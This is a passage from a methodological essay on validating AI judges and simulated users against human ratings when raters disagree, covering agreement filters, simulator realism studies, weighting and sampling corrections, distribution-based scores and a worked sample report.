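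The older test has the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues expected high disagreement to make passing unlikely, because comparisons with inconsistent annotators are noisy, but the noise averages out with enough items. If people agree only by chance, a random model does as well as a held-out person, and the margin ensures that it passes. On SOMOS, a set of synthetic speech ratings with a human alpha of 0.05, six of seven models passed the older test and all seven passed AltRA-Test.

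A unanimity filter has the opposite effect and makes AltRA-Test impossible to pass. It raises human alpha to 1, which reduces the test's margin to zero. Passing requires the mixed panel's alpha plus the margin to exceed the human alpha, and even if a model matched every label, the sum would only equal it.

When human raters agree reasonably well, passing AltRA-Test seems informative. Omar and colleagues checked the test on images with known correct labels, using 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 47% of the model-dataset pairs tested passed with the model's best prompt.

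The two tests gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases, but on a dataset of irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. A model can also pass with a whole panel of raters but fail with particular groups. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four models passed with the full pool of raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

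### Fair comparisons on contested items

A comparison on contested items is fair only if the judge and a human are scored against the same target and neither one's ratings were used to select the items. Three raters per item are enough if one of them takes the judge's role. The other two raters' labels are used both to select the items and as the target for the third rater and the judge. Using separate panels for selecting and scoring takes about six raters. With either method, the result is uncertain when there are few contested items. The readability benchmark had only nine pieces of code with low consensus, too few to rank the judges.

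The human rater should also come from the panel whose ratings are the target. In Narayanan's data, the judge's relevance ratings correlated at 0.594 with the experts' average, and a held-out expert's correlated at 0.595 with the other two. The same judge barely predicted the crowdworkers' ratings and did far worse than a held-out crowdworker. The expert baseline may be too high, because the experts had seen one another's scores.

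For tasks without a single correct answer, *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends scoring a judge against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. This method penalizes a judge less for missing a narrow majority than a wide one, while scoring against the majority vote penalizes both equally. The paper also proposes reporting a judge's performance as the number of people whose combined answers would score as well. In the 70/30 example, the proxy matches a rater 80.5% of the time and another person does so 82.3%, so the proxy is worth slightly less than one rater.

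If a contested item has a correct answer, scoring an AI judge and a human rater by their agreement with other people can favour the less accurate of the two. Resnick and colleagues describe labels that are right 90% of the time. A classifier that is always right matches 90% of them, but so does one that is right only 80% of the time and repeats all the labels' mistakes. A human rater who shares the panel's misconceptions has the same advantage over a more accurate judge. On such items, a fair comparison scores both the judge and the person against verified answers.

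## Simulated users and the variety of real ones

Researchers can check a judge against a verified answer when an item has one, but there is rarely a single correct next message for a simulated user. When an airline's agent refuses to waive a fee, some customers accept, some argue and some give up. A good simulator should produce each reaction about as often as real customers do. Its target is therefore a range of behaviour, much like the spread of reasonable answers to an indeterminate item.

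### Always giving the most common response

In a hypothetical test, customers face two situations. When the agent asks for an order number, they all give it. When the agent refuses to waive a fee, 40% accept, 35% argue and 25% give up. One simulator always gives the most common response, and another varies its responses in the same proportions as the customers.

| | Most common response | Same mix as people |
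|---|---|---|
| Order number: matches a random customer | 100% | 100% |
| Order number: overlap with customers' mix | 100% | 100% |
| Fee refusal: matches a random customer | 40% | 34.5% |
| Fee refusal: overlap with customers' mix | 40% | 100% |

The overlap, one of several ways to compare two distributions, adds up the smaller of the two shares for each response. An agreement filter would keep only the request for an order number, where both simulators look perfect. Even if researchers keep the fee refusal, scoring simulators by how often they match individual customers still favors the uniform one, because the varied one matches only 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time.

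The missing reactions also distort tests of the agent. Suppose the agent completes the task for 90% of customers who accept the refusal, 60% of those who argue and none of those who give up. Its success rate in this situation is 57% with real customers and 90% with the simulator that always accepts.

Few validations seem to keep only the situations on which users agree, and none of the simulator studies reviewed here did. These studies show that simulated users vary less than real ones, but they don't show the effect of filtering for agreement.

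The nearest evidence is from *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well models predict the spread of a group's answers to multiple-choice questions. It compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a language model to follow requests. It scored a prediction 0 if it was no better than an even spread over the options and 100 if it was perfect. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions that most people answered the same way. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions tuning made the predictions worse. A test that used only questions with a consensus would therefore overstate the benefit of tuning.

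On a divisive question, though, a model that spreads its prediction evenly will be nearly right even if it has learned little about people, so the untuned models may not have learned more than the tuned ones. Hu and colleagues also used different methods for the two groups, reading the untuned models' probabilities directly but asking the tuned models to state percentages. Even a model that predicts a spread accurately may not reproduce it when playing users. It could correctly state that 35% of customers would argue and still accept the refusal every time it played a customer.

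### Simulated customers compared with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests and a model usually plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, with three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

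They measured likeness with a User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100. Four concern behaviour: communication style, how customers share information, how they seek or give clarification, and how they react to errors. The others compare the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of the agent. For each behaviour, with M as the simulator's average and H as the human one, the score is

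2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

When the researchers compared separate groups of people with each other, the index averaged 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. Simulators were particularly weak on communication style, where none scored above 61, compared with 87 for people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier was asked for identification, replied with just a name and postcode, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave the same details in friendly full sentences and finished in three turns.

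The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to realistic behaviour. A simulator can therefore lower an agent's success rate without behaving more like a person.

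These success rates come from an automatic check of the final database, which often conflicted with the customers' opinions. People considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The gap of up to 14 points is therefore a difference in how often the agent left the database in the expected state, not in how often it satisfied the customer.

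The index also measures variety poorly, because it compares averages. If every simulated customer were polite in 15% of messages, the politeness score would be nearly perfect, even if some real customers were always polite and others never were. The index includes variation in message length within a conversation, but not how much customers differ from one another.

The human conversations may also have been less varied than real ones. An AI judge checked whether participants had played their roles and answered the survey properly, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. When they tested this judge on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. The judge filtered for quality rather than agreement, but it could still have removed some unusual, genuine behaviour.

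Asking a simulator to act more like a person did not solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

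Simulated users also approach open-ended planning differently from people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users, on trips, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. People more often worked step by step, whereas simulated users tended to ask for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The comparison was imperfectly matched because people worked on 79 tasks with assistants from several companies, while simulated users worked on 22 tasks with GPT models only.

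### Results by simulator model and user group

The choice of simulator can change an agent's score even when nothing else changes. In *Lost in Simulation*, researchers tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks with four different models playing the customer:

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
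| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The researchers could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5's higher figure reflected greater ability or earlier exposure to the benchmark in training.

They also recruited people in four countries, each of whom completed four of 18 tasks. The 18 tasks included three at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated customer in five attempts. The simulated success rate on these tasks is 50% by design. The calibration error in the table is the average absolute gap, in percentage points, between the success rates with people and with the simulator at each difficulty level.

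| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
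| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated 50% is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between these groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, the Standard American English speakers were White and the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study cannot separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not significant.

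Even for speakers of Standard American English, whose average success rate closely matched the simulated one, the simulator erred in both directions. Among all US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five attempts per task are too few to measure difficulty well. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts. This sampling error can't explain the difference between dialect groups, since the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated rates.

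Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than conversations with real users. The researchers examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the real ones. They blamed the user alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the real ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would see too few of the misunderstandings and partly followed instructions that cause problems with real users.

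### Faults that simulator metrics miss

A high likeness score is reassuring only if the score drops when a simulator behaves badly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, published in November 2026, tested whether scores drop by planting ten faults in a simulator. The researchers took real sessions in which people worked with agents on things such as apps and designs, and replayed each one with a normal simulated user and with a faulty one. They counted a fault as detected if at least one score in an evaluation suite reliably fell.

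The SimulatorArena and SWE-Together suites each detected six faults, and the VISTA suite detected five. The behaviour scores from the Sim2Real study detected none, but their designers had used them on customer service conversations, not on this kind of work.

All four suites missed the simulated user's favouritism toward one agent. This fault is hard to see in a single conversation because some real users also excuse errors and accept imperfect work. Comparing how the simulator treats different agents makes it visible.

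When the simulated user approved broken work, faulty groups of conversations scored better than normal ones in nearly every comparison on the VISTA measure that best separated the two. In one replay without a planted fault, the user's goal changed from making videos about alternate history to making videos about internet mysteries, but VISTA's score for consistent goals and SWE-Together's score for preserving the user's intentions were both perfect.

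The researchers therefore propose checking whether a simulator ranks agents as real users do, whether its users behave like real ones as a group, and whether each simulated user keeps the goals, constraints and manner of the person it represents. A simulator can get the overall mix of behaviours right while assigning them to the wrong people. None of the six simulators they compared on 351 real sessions was best on all three checks.

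Their own suite detected all ten faults, but they had chosen the faults themselves, so it needs testing on faults chosen by others. It was also much worse at detecting favouritism when only some conversations were biased. When a tenth were biased, its ranking score separated faulty groups from normal ones barely better than chance.

### Dividing by people's own consistency

Some studies allow for human inconsistency without discarding anything. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 people by giving a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with them. Each person answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and again two weeks later. The simulations matched people's original answers 68.85% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second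 gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Simulations based only on demographic details reached 0.71.

An invented example shows how this differs from filtering. A person answers 100 questions twice and gives the same answer both times to 80. A simulation matches the person's first answer on 62 of those 80 and on 7 of the other 20.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 69 / 100 | 69% |
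| Keep only consistently answered questions | 62 / 80 | 77.5% |
| Divide by self-consistency | 69 / 80 | 0.86 |

For any one person, dividing gives a score at least as high as filtering does, because it also counts matches on questions the person answered inconsistently. Dividing can't change which simulation of that person scores higher, because it rescales them all equally, but filtering can, because it changes the set of questions.

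Raw accuracy is the better guide for someone who wants to use a simulated answer in place of a person's. In the study by Park and colleagues, nearly a third of the simulated answers were wrong. The normalised figure of 85% means that the simulations came fairly close to the consistency people showed over two weeks, not that 85% of the answers were right.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. If a person answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, independently each time, two of their answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A simulation that always answers "yes" will match the person's answer 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80/0.68 ≈ 1.18. As with raw matching, a simulator can score higher on this measure by always giving the most common response.

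Measuring variety therefore requires a separate score. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a set of 19 studies of simulations of particular people, reports both how close each simulated answer was to the person's own and how well simulated and real answers correlated across people. If five people answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, a simulation that always answers 4 is 90% accurate by the first measure but captures none of the differences between them.

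In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues found a similar problem in games where people decided how to divide or invest money. The models with the smallest errors gave nearly everyone the same answer. These models were trained on participants' own answers, and their errors were 0.24 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for models that only received descriptions or answers in a prompt.

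On the survey questions, the standard deviation of answers simulated from demographic details was only 70% of that of the real answers. Adding interviews and other survey answers raised it to 87%. Researchers often measure effects relative to the standard deviation, so too little spread can make the difference between two experimental groups look larger than it is. In five simulated experiments, effects were typically 8.2 times as large as the real ones with demographic details alone, and 4.9 times as large with the richer information. A researcher who used these effects to plan a study would recruit too few people.

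## How to validate a proxy without discarding disagreement

### The case for filtering

The best argument for dropping contested items is that their labels are noisy, and noise can hide real differences between proxies. If one AI judge is right 90% of the time, another is right 70% of the time, and the reference label is right with probability L, independently of both, the gap in measured agreement is 20 × (2L − 1) points. That gap is 18 points when labels are right 95% of the time but only 4 points when they are right 60% of the time, and a study would need about 20 times as many items to detect the smaller gap.

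In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) argue for testing language software on settled cases. In their model, annotators label easy items reliably and hard items as if by tossing a coin, so a system gains or loses points on hard items by luck. Because coin tosses sometimes match, annotators will agree on some hard items too, and the paper shows how to estimate how many. In the 70/30 example, hard items still make up 13% of the items all three raters agree on.

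In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. (TASTE is unrelated to TasteBench and Taste-Bench.) The task has no answer key, so they had a strong reason to filter, and looked for cases on which people agree. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them read each set of three proposals answering the same question. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often the resulting preferences matched those of researchers outside the discussion.

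| Preferences kept | Same question | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | – |
| All, after discussion | 49% | – |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 64% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 79% |

These rules left 166 pairs. Four proposals appeared in a large share of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%. If the researchers were equally reliable and made independent errors, the unfiltered labels, with 53% agreement, would be right 62% of the time, and the filtered labels, with 77% agreement, would be right 87% of the time. A real gap of 20 points between two models would then appear as 5 points with the unfiltered labels and 15 with the filtered ones.

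That is a real gain, but a score on the pairs that passed the filter measures accuracy on clear pairs only. The published counts suggest that the filter kept about 6% of the researchers' final preferences between proposals for the same question and under 2% of those between proposals for different questions. The best of the 19 models tested, Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. Its score on the other pairs could be higher or lower.

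The filter also affected whose judgments the benchmark includes. One researcher supplied the labels for 110 of the 166 pairs, and for 38 of the 92 that remained after the cap. Four of the ten researchers supplied none. The benchmark therefore over-represents the taste of researchers who felt sure of their scores.

Only some of the discarded disagreement was error. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. The model attributed 17% to a misread proposal and 9% to ignorance of earlier work, both of which discussion can fix. But it attributed 23% to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% to different priorities. A laboratory that wants AI to help choose research projects will often face the last two kinds of disagreement.

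Even among the 92 pairs, a majority of the outside researchers' comparisons supported the label on only 63. A majority contradicted it on 16, and the other 13 had no majority. Keeping only the 63 would raise Fable 5's score from 60% to 64% and lower another model's, Kimi K3's, from 59% to 57%. That would turn a near tie into a 7-point lead, although with 63 pairs each score has a standard error of about 6 points.

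### A validation protocol

Researchers can keep the benefit of clean labels without discarding contested items by reporting results on both. Much of this is routine in medicine. STARD 2015 is a 30-item checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, and QUADAS-2, from 2011, is a set of questions reviewers use to judge whether such a study is biased. The protocol below adapts their advice and adds separate panels and a human baseline, which neither includes.

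1. **Define the intended use.** STARD asks authors to state a test's intended use and clinical role. In TASTE, Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the pairs that answered different questions but only 31% of the 18 pairs that answered the same one, when it could see the questions. A developer who wants a judge to choose among answers to a single question should care mainly about the 31%, imprecise as it is.

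2. **Sample items from that use.** The sample should be random, and researchers should draw it before anyone has rated the items. STARD asks whether patients formed a consecutive series, a random one or a convenience sample, and QUADAS-2 asks whether the study avoided inappropriate exclusions. For a user simulator, the sample should cover the range of users as well as the range of tasks.

3. **Keep every rating.** The data should show who gave each rating and what each person answered before any discussion or vote. Three ratings per item is a sensible minimum. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, moving from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than any other factor they varied. Decisions based on a single rating differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items.

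4. **Report the retained share.** STARD recommends a flow diagram that counts the patients at each stage, and the same diagram works for items. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can tell how urgently a patient needs care, gives enough detail to work the share out. Of its 914 cases, 217 divided the doctors who rated them and another 170 fell on the border between two levels of urgency. The main accuracy figures, which reach 85%, therefore cover 527 cases, or 58%.

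5. **Give results by level of agreement, and overall.** The overall figure should weight each level by its share of the original sample. Elangovan and colleagues recommend the breakdown by agreement, and STARD has a similar item on the severity of patients' disease. The report should also give the mix of labels at each level, since filtering can change it.

6. **Use one panel to group the items and another to score them.** Otherwise chance disagreements within the panel affect both the grouping and the scores. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) takes a similar precaution when training models to predict the spread of human answers. It trains on the answers of 80 annotators and tests against those of 20 others.

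7. **Include a matched human baseline.** A person whose ratings had no part in the grouping should take the judge's role and face the same target labels as the judge.

8. **Publish limits for items without a usable label.** The worst-case limits described earlier need only the retained share and the score on retained items. QUADAS-2 asks whether the analysis included every patient, and STARD asks how the researchers handled indeterminate and missing results. If the proxy itself can call a tie or decline to answer, a 3-by-2 table keeps those verdicts visible.

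*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows why a validation report should state how unclear items were handled. In the study, 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without advice from an AI classifier. When their answers were scored against the labels of a public database, the advice raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays and found 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, scored against the panel's labels, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The gain was also not significant when the 23 indeterminate X-rays were all counted as healthy, or all as arthritic.

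The exclusion also changed the mix of labels. Of the 27 remaining X-rays, 21 showed arthritis, so calling every one arthritic would have been 77.8% accurate, the same as the AI classifier.

### Weighting the retained items

Many existing datasets have already lost their contested items. If researchers know each item's chance of having survived the filter, they can give the survivors unequal weights to make up for the missing ones. An item of a kind that survives one time in four then counts as four items. With c = 1 if the proxy was right on a retained item and 0 if it was wrong, and s as the item's chance of retention, the estimate is

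accuracy = Σ (c / s) / Σ (1 / s)

In the 70/30 example, a unanimity filter with three raters retains 91.3% of easy items and 31.75% of hard ones. Each retained easy item therefore counts as 1.10 items and each retained hard one as 3.15. Easy items that survive are 63.9% of the original sample, and hard ones 9.5%, so

(0.639 × 1.10 × 95% + 0.095 × 3.15 × 60%) / (0.639 × 1.10 + 0.095 × 3.15) = 84.5%

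This is the proxy's true accuracy on all items, compared with 90.5% on the retained items without weights.

Corbin and colleagues tested this method, called inverse-probability weighting, in their clinical simulations. The weighted estimates recovered the model's true accuracy of 75%, whether the test set over-represented easy cases or hard ones. They were less precise, with a 95% range of 73% to 78%, compared with 75% to 76% for a test set that included every case.

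The simulations worked so well because Corbin and colleagues had set the chances of retention themselves. In a real dataset, researchers would have to estimate them from observable features, such as an item's topic or length, and two unanimous items can look alike even though one is hard. Suppose half the items in the 70/30 example concern a topic where 10% are hard, and the other half a topic where 50% are. Weighting by topic lowers the estimate only from 90.5% to 89.8%, less than a point of the 6-point inflation, because hard items are still underrepresented within each topic.

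Weighting cannot correct for a kind of item that the filter removes entirely. If the raters always split on hard items, only easy ones remain, and the measured accuracy is 95% however they are weighted. A request with two equally good readings, such as the one to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, will almost never get a unanimous vote from a large panel, so a filtered dataset may contain no item that can represent it.

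Blood tests that doctors skip on a model's advice pose the same problem, since nobody learns what the results would have been. Corbin and colleagues propose that the system randomly withhold its advice in, for example, 5% of the cases where it would have advised skipping the test, and that each of these cases count as 20. In their simulations this recovered the model's true performance, although the estimate became noisier as the system withheld advice less often. The equivalent for an agreement filter is to exempt a random share of contested items and find out their correct answers.

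### Labelling a sample of the discarded items

This takes fewer labels than one might expect. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

items. If the developer in the 70/30 example expects the proxy to be right on about 60% of the discarded items and will accept a margin of 10 points, the formula gives 92. The discarded items are 26.6% of the whole, so a 10-point error on them shifts the overall accuracy by only 2.7 points.

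The developer then combines the two parts. Three raters' unanimous labels put the proxy at 90.1% on retained items, and experts find it right on 68% of the sampled ones:

0.734 × 90.1% + 0.266 × 68% = 84.2%

This estimate is slightly below the true 84.5% because a few unanimous labels are wrong. With 1,000 items in the original sample, the margin of error is about 3 points. Without the 92 expert labels, the developer would have only the worst-case limits of 66% and 93%. The expert labels can also anchor a latent-class model of the raters.

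*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues) studies how to spread such checks over groups of items, using AI judgements of whether documents were relevant to a search. The overall estimate is the sum of each group's result times W, the group's share of all items. Its variance is the sum of the variance of each group's result times W². Grouping items by the AI judge's own verdict cut the number of human labels needed by up to 85% compared with simple random sampling.

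The saving depends on how well the groups separate the proxy's right verdicts from its wrong ones. In the 70/30 example, grouping items by whether the raters were unanimous would save only about 8% of the labels needed to estimate overall accuracy. The main reason to sample the discarded items separately is to learn how the proxy does on them. A developer who also groups by the proxy's verdict could get some of the larger saving.

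Getting trustworthy labels is the hard part, because people could not agree on the discarded items. In TASTE, each researcher had 18 minutes to work alone on a set of three proposals and 12 minutes to discuss it. With 45 sets and four researchers per set, that took 90 hours of work for 92 usable pairs, or about an hour per pair, and the filter had picked out the clearest pairs. Verifying 92 discarded items could easily take longer.

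Having experts discuss their disagreements may not resolve them either. In the study by Baltay and colleagues, three readers met to resolve their disagreements about X-rays and still left almost half of the images indeterminate. Before the meeting, their separate ratings of whether arthritis was present had a kappa of only 0.381. Kappa was 0.517 on the 27 X-rays they could settle, but Baltay and colleagues warn against treating this as the panel's overall reliability because it leaves out the cases the panel found hardest. Some X-rays with identical sets of ratings also received different final grades.

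A developer should therefore let the experts answer "no single correct answer" and report how often they do. If the experts could not decide whether the proxy was right on 10 of the 92 sampled items, its overall accuracy could fall anywhere in a range 2.9 points wide, before allowing for sampling error. If they decided instead that those 10 items had no single correct answer, accuracy would not apply to them, and the proxy would need a different kind of score.

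### Scoring against the spread of human answers

For an indeterminate item, the target can be the proportions in which people give each answer. The researchers run the proxy many times, or ask it to state percentages, and measure how far its proportions are from the human ones. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With P as the human share of each answer, M as the proxy's share and Q as the average of the two,

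JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/Q) + ½ Σ M log₂(M/Q)

where the sums run over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if people and the proxy have no answer in common.

Take an invented case that uses the four levels of urgency in AcuityBench: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Of the doctors who read a patient's message, 60% choose "within weeks" and 40% "within 48 hours". A proxy always answers "within weeks". The averages are then 80% and 20%, and

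JS = ½ [0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2)] + ½ [1 × log₂(1/0.8)] = 0.24

The table compares this proxy with three others.

| Proxy's answers | Matches a random doctor | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "within weeks" | 60% | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 70% "within weeks", 30% "within 48 hours" | 54% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 60% "within weeks", 40% "emergency" | 36% | 0.40 | 0.4 |
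| 60% "within weeks", 40% "stay at home" | 36% | 0.40 | 0.8 |

The proxy that never varies again scores best on percent agreement, while the one whose answers are spread almost like the doctors' scores best on the divergence. The divergence doesn't account for the order of the answers, so it is the same for the last two proxies. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of levels the proxy's answers would have to move to match the human proportions. It is twice as large for the proxy that sends people home, because "stay at home" is two levels away from "within 48 hours", while "emergency" is only one level away from it.

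*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition to predict how annotators disagree. The competition scores predictions with the Wasserstein distance for ordered scales and the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares, for other labels. Earlier rounds used cross-entropy, which later research found to behave counterintuitively. For example, it becomes infinite if a system rules out an answer that even one person gave.

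With few raters, chance alone produces some divergence. If only five doctors read the message, a proxy that reproduced the true 60–40 split exactly would still score about 0.05 on average, because five people often split differently. These scores therefore need a human baseline too, such as the divergence between two separate groups of people. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), groups of human annotators differed from one another by 0.35 on the detailed labels. A combination of several models differed from people by 0.39, which is quite good by comparison, while GPT-5 differed by 0.47 and a randomized baseline by 0.69.

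Elangovan and colleagues suggest another method for datasets with only about three ratings per item. They group items by their median human rating, or by the most common label when labels are unordered, and compare the pooled human and AI ratings within each group. Pooling gives smoother proportions but can hide mistakes on single items. If an AI judge gave a 4 to a summary that everyone rated 1, the error would barely show in a large group. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items on which people agree.

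In AcuityBench, five doctors rated each case that needed new labels and could choose a border between two acuity levels. The benchmark kept the 217 cases on which they disagreed, with a set of answers for each. Linzmayer and colleagues ran 12 models five times on each of these cases and found that none closely matched the proportions of doctors who chose each answer. The models' answers were generally more concentrated than the doctors'.

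Scores of this kind suit only items that have more than one reasonable answer. If 40% of raters get a number theory question wrong, a judge should not reproduce their errors. A good score also does not show that a judge's answers reflect the reasons people disagree, because a judge that answered at random in the right proportions would score perfectly.

### A sample report

The report below applies the protocol to the 70/30 example, with every result set to its expected value. Five people rated each item independently. The first three ratings were used only to group the items and to label the unanimous ones. The fourth was the target label for the comparison with a person, and the fifth was the human baseline.

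| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Picking the correct one of two possible answers |
| Sample | 1,000 items, drawn at random from those the proxy will judge, with no exclusions |
| Retained share | 73.4% (734 items unanimous, 266 split 2–1) |
| Agreement with unanimous labels | 90.1% |
| Expert check of unanimous labels | 49 of 50 correct |
| Proxy's accuracy on split items | 68% ± 9.5 points, from 92 items with expert answers |
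| Indeterminate items | None among the 142 that experts checked |
| **Estimated accuracy on all items** | **84.2% ± 3.0 points** |
| Limits without the expert answers | 66% to 93% |
| Estimated inflation from keeping only unanimous items | 5.9 points |

Agreement with the fourth rater:

| Level of agreement among the first three raters | Items | Proxy | Fifth rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 734 | 87.2% | 89.0% |
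| Split 2–1 | 266 | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 80.5% | 82.3% |

The proxy scores slightly lower than a person at both levels. Over all items, the difference is 1.8 points with a margin of error of 2.7, so a developer could report that the proxy agrees with people about as well as another person does. The developer should also report the 90.1%, alongside the retained share of 73.4%.
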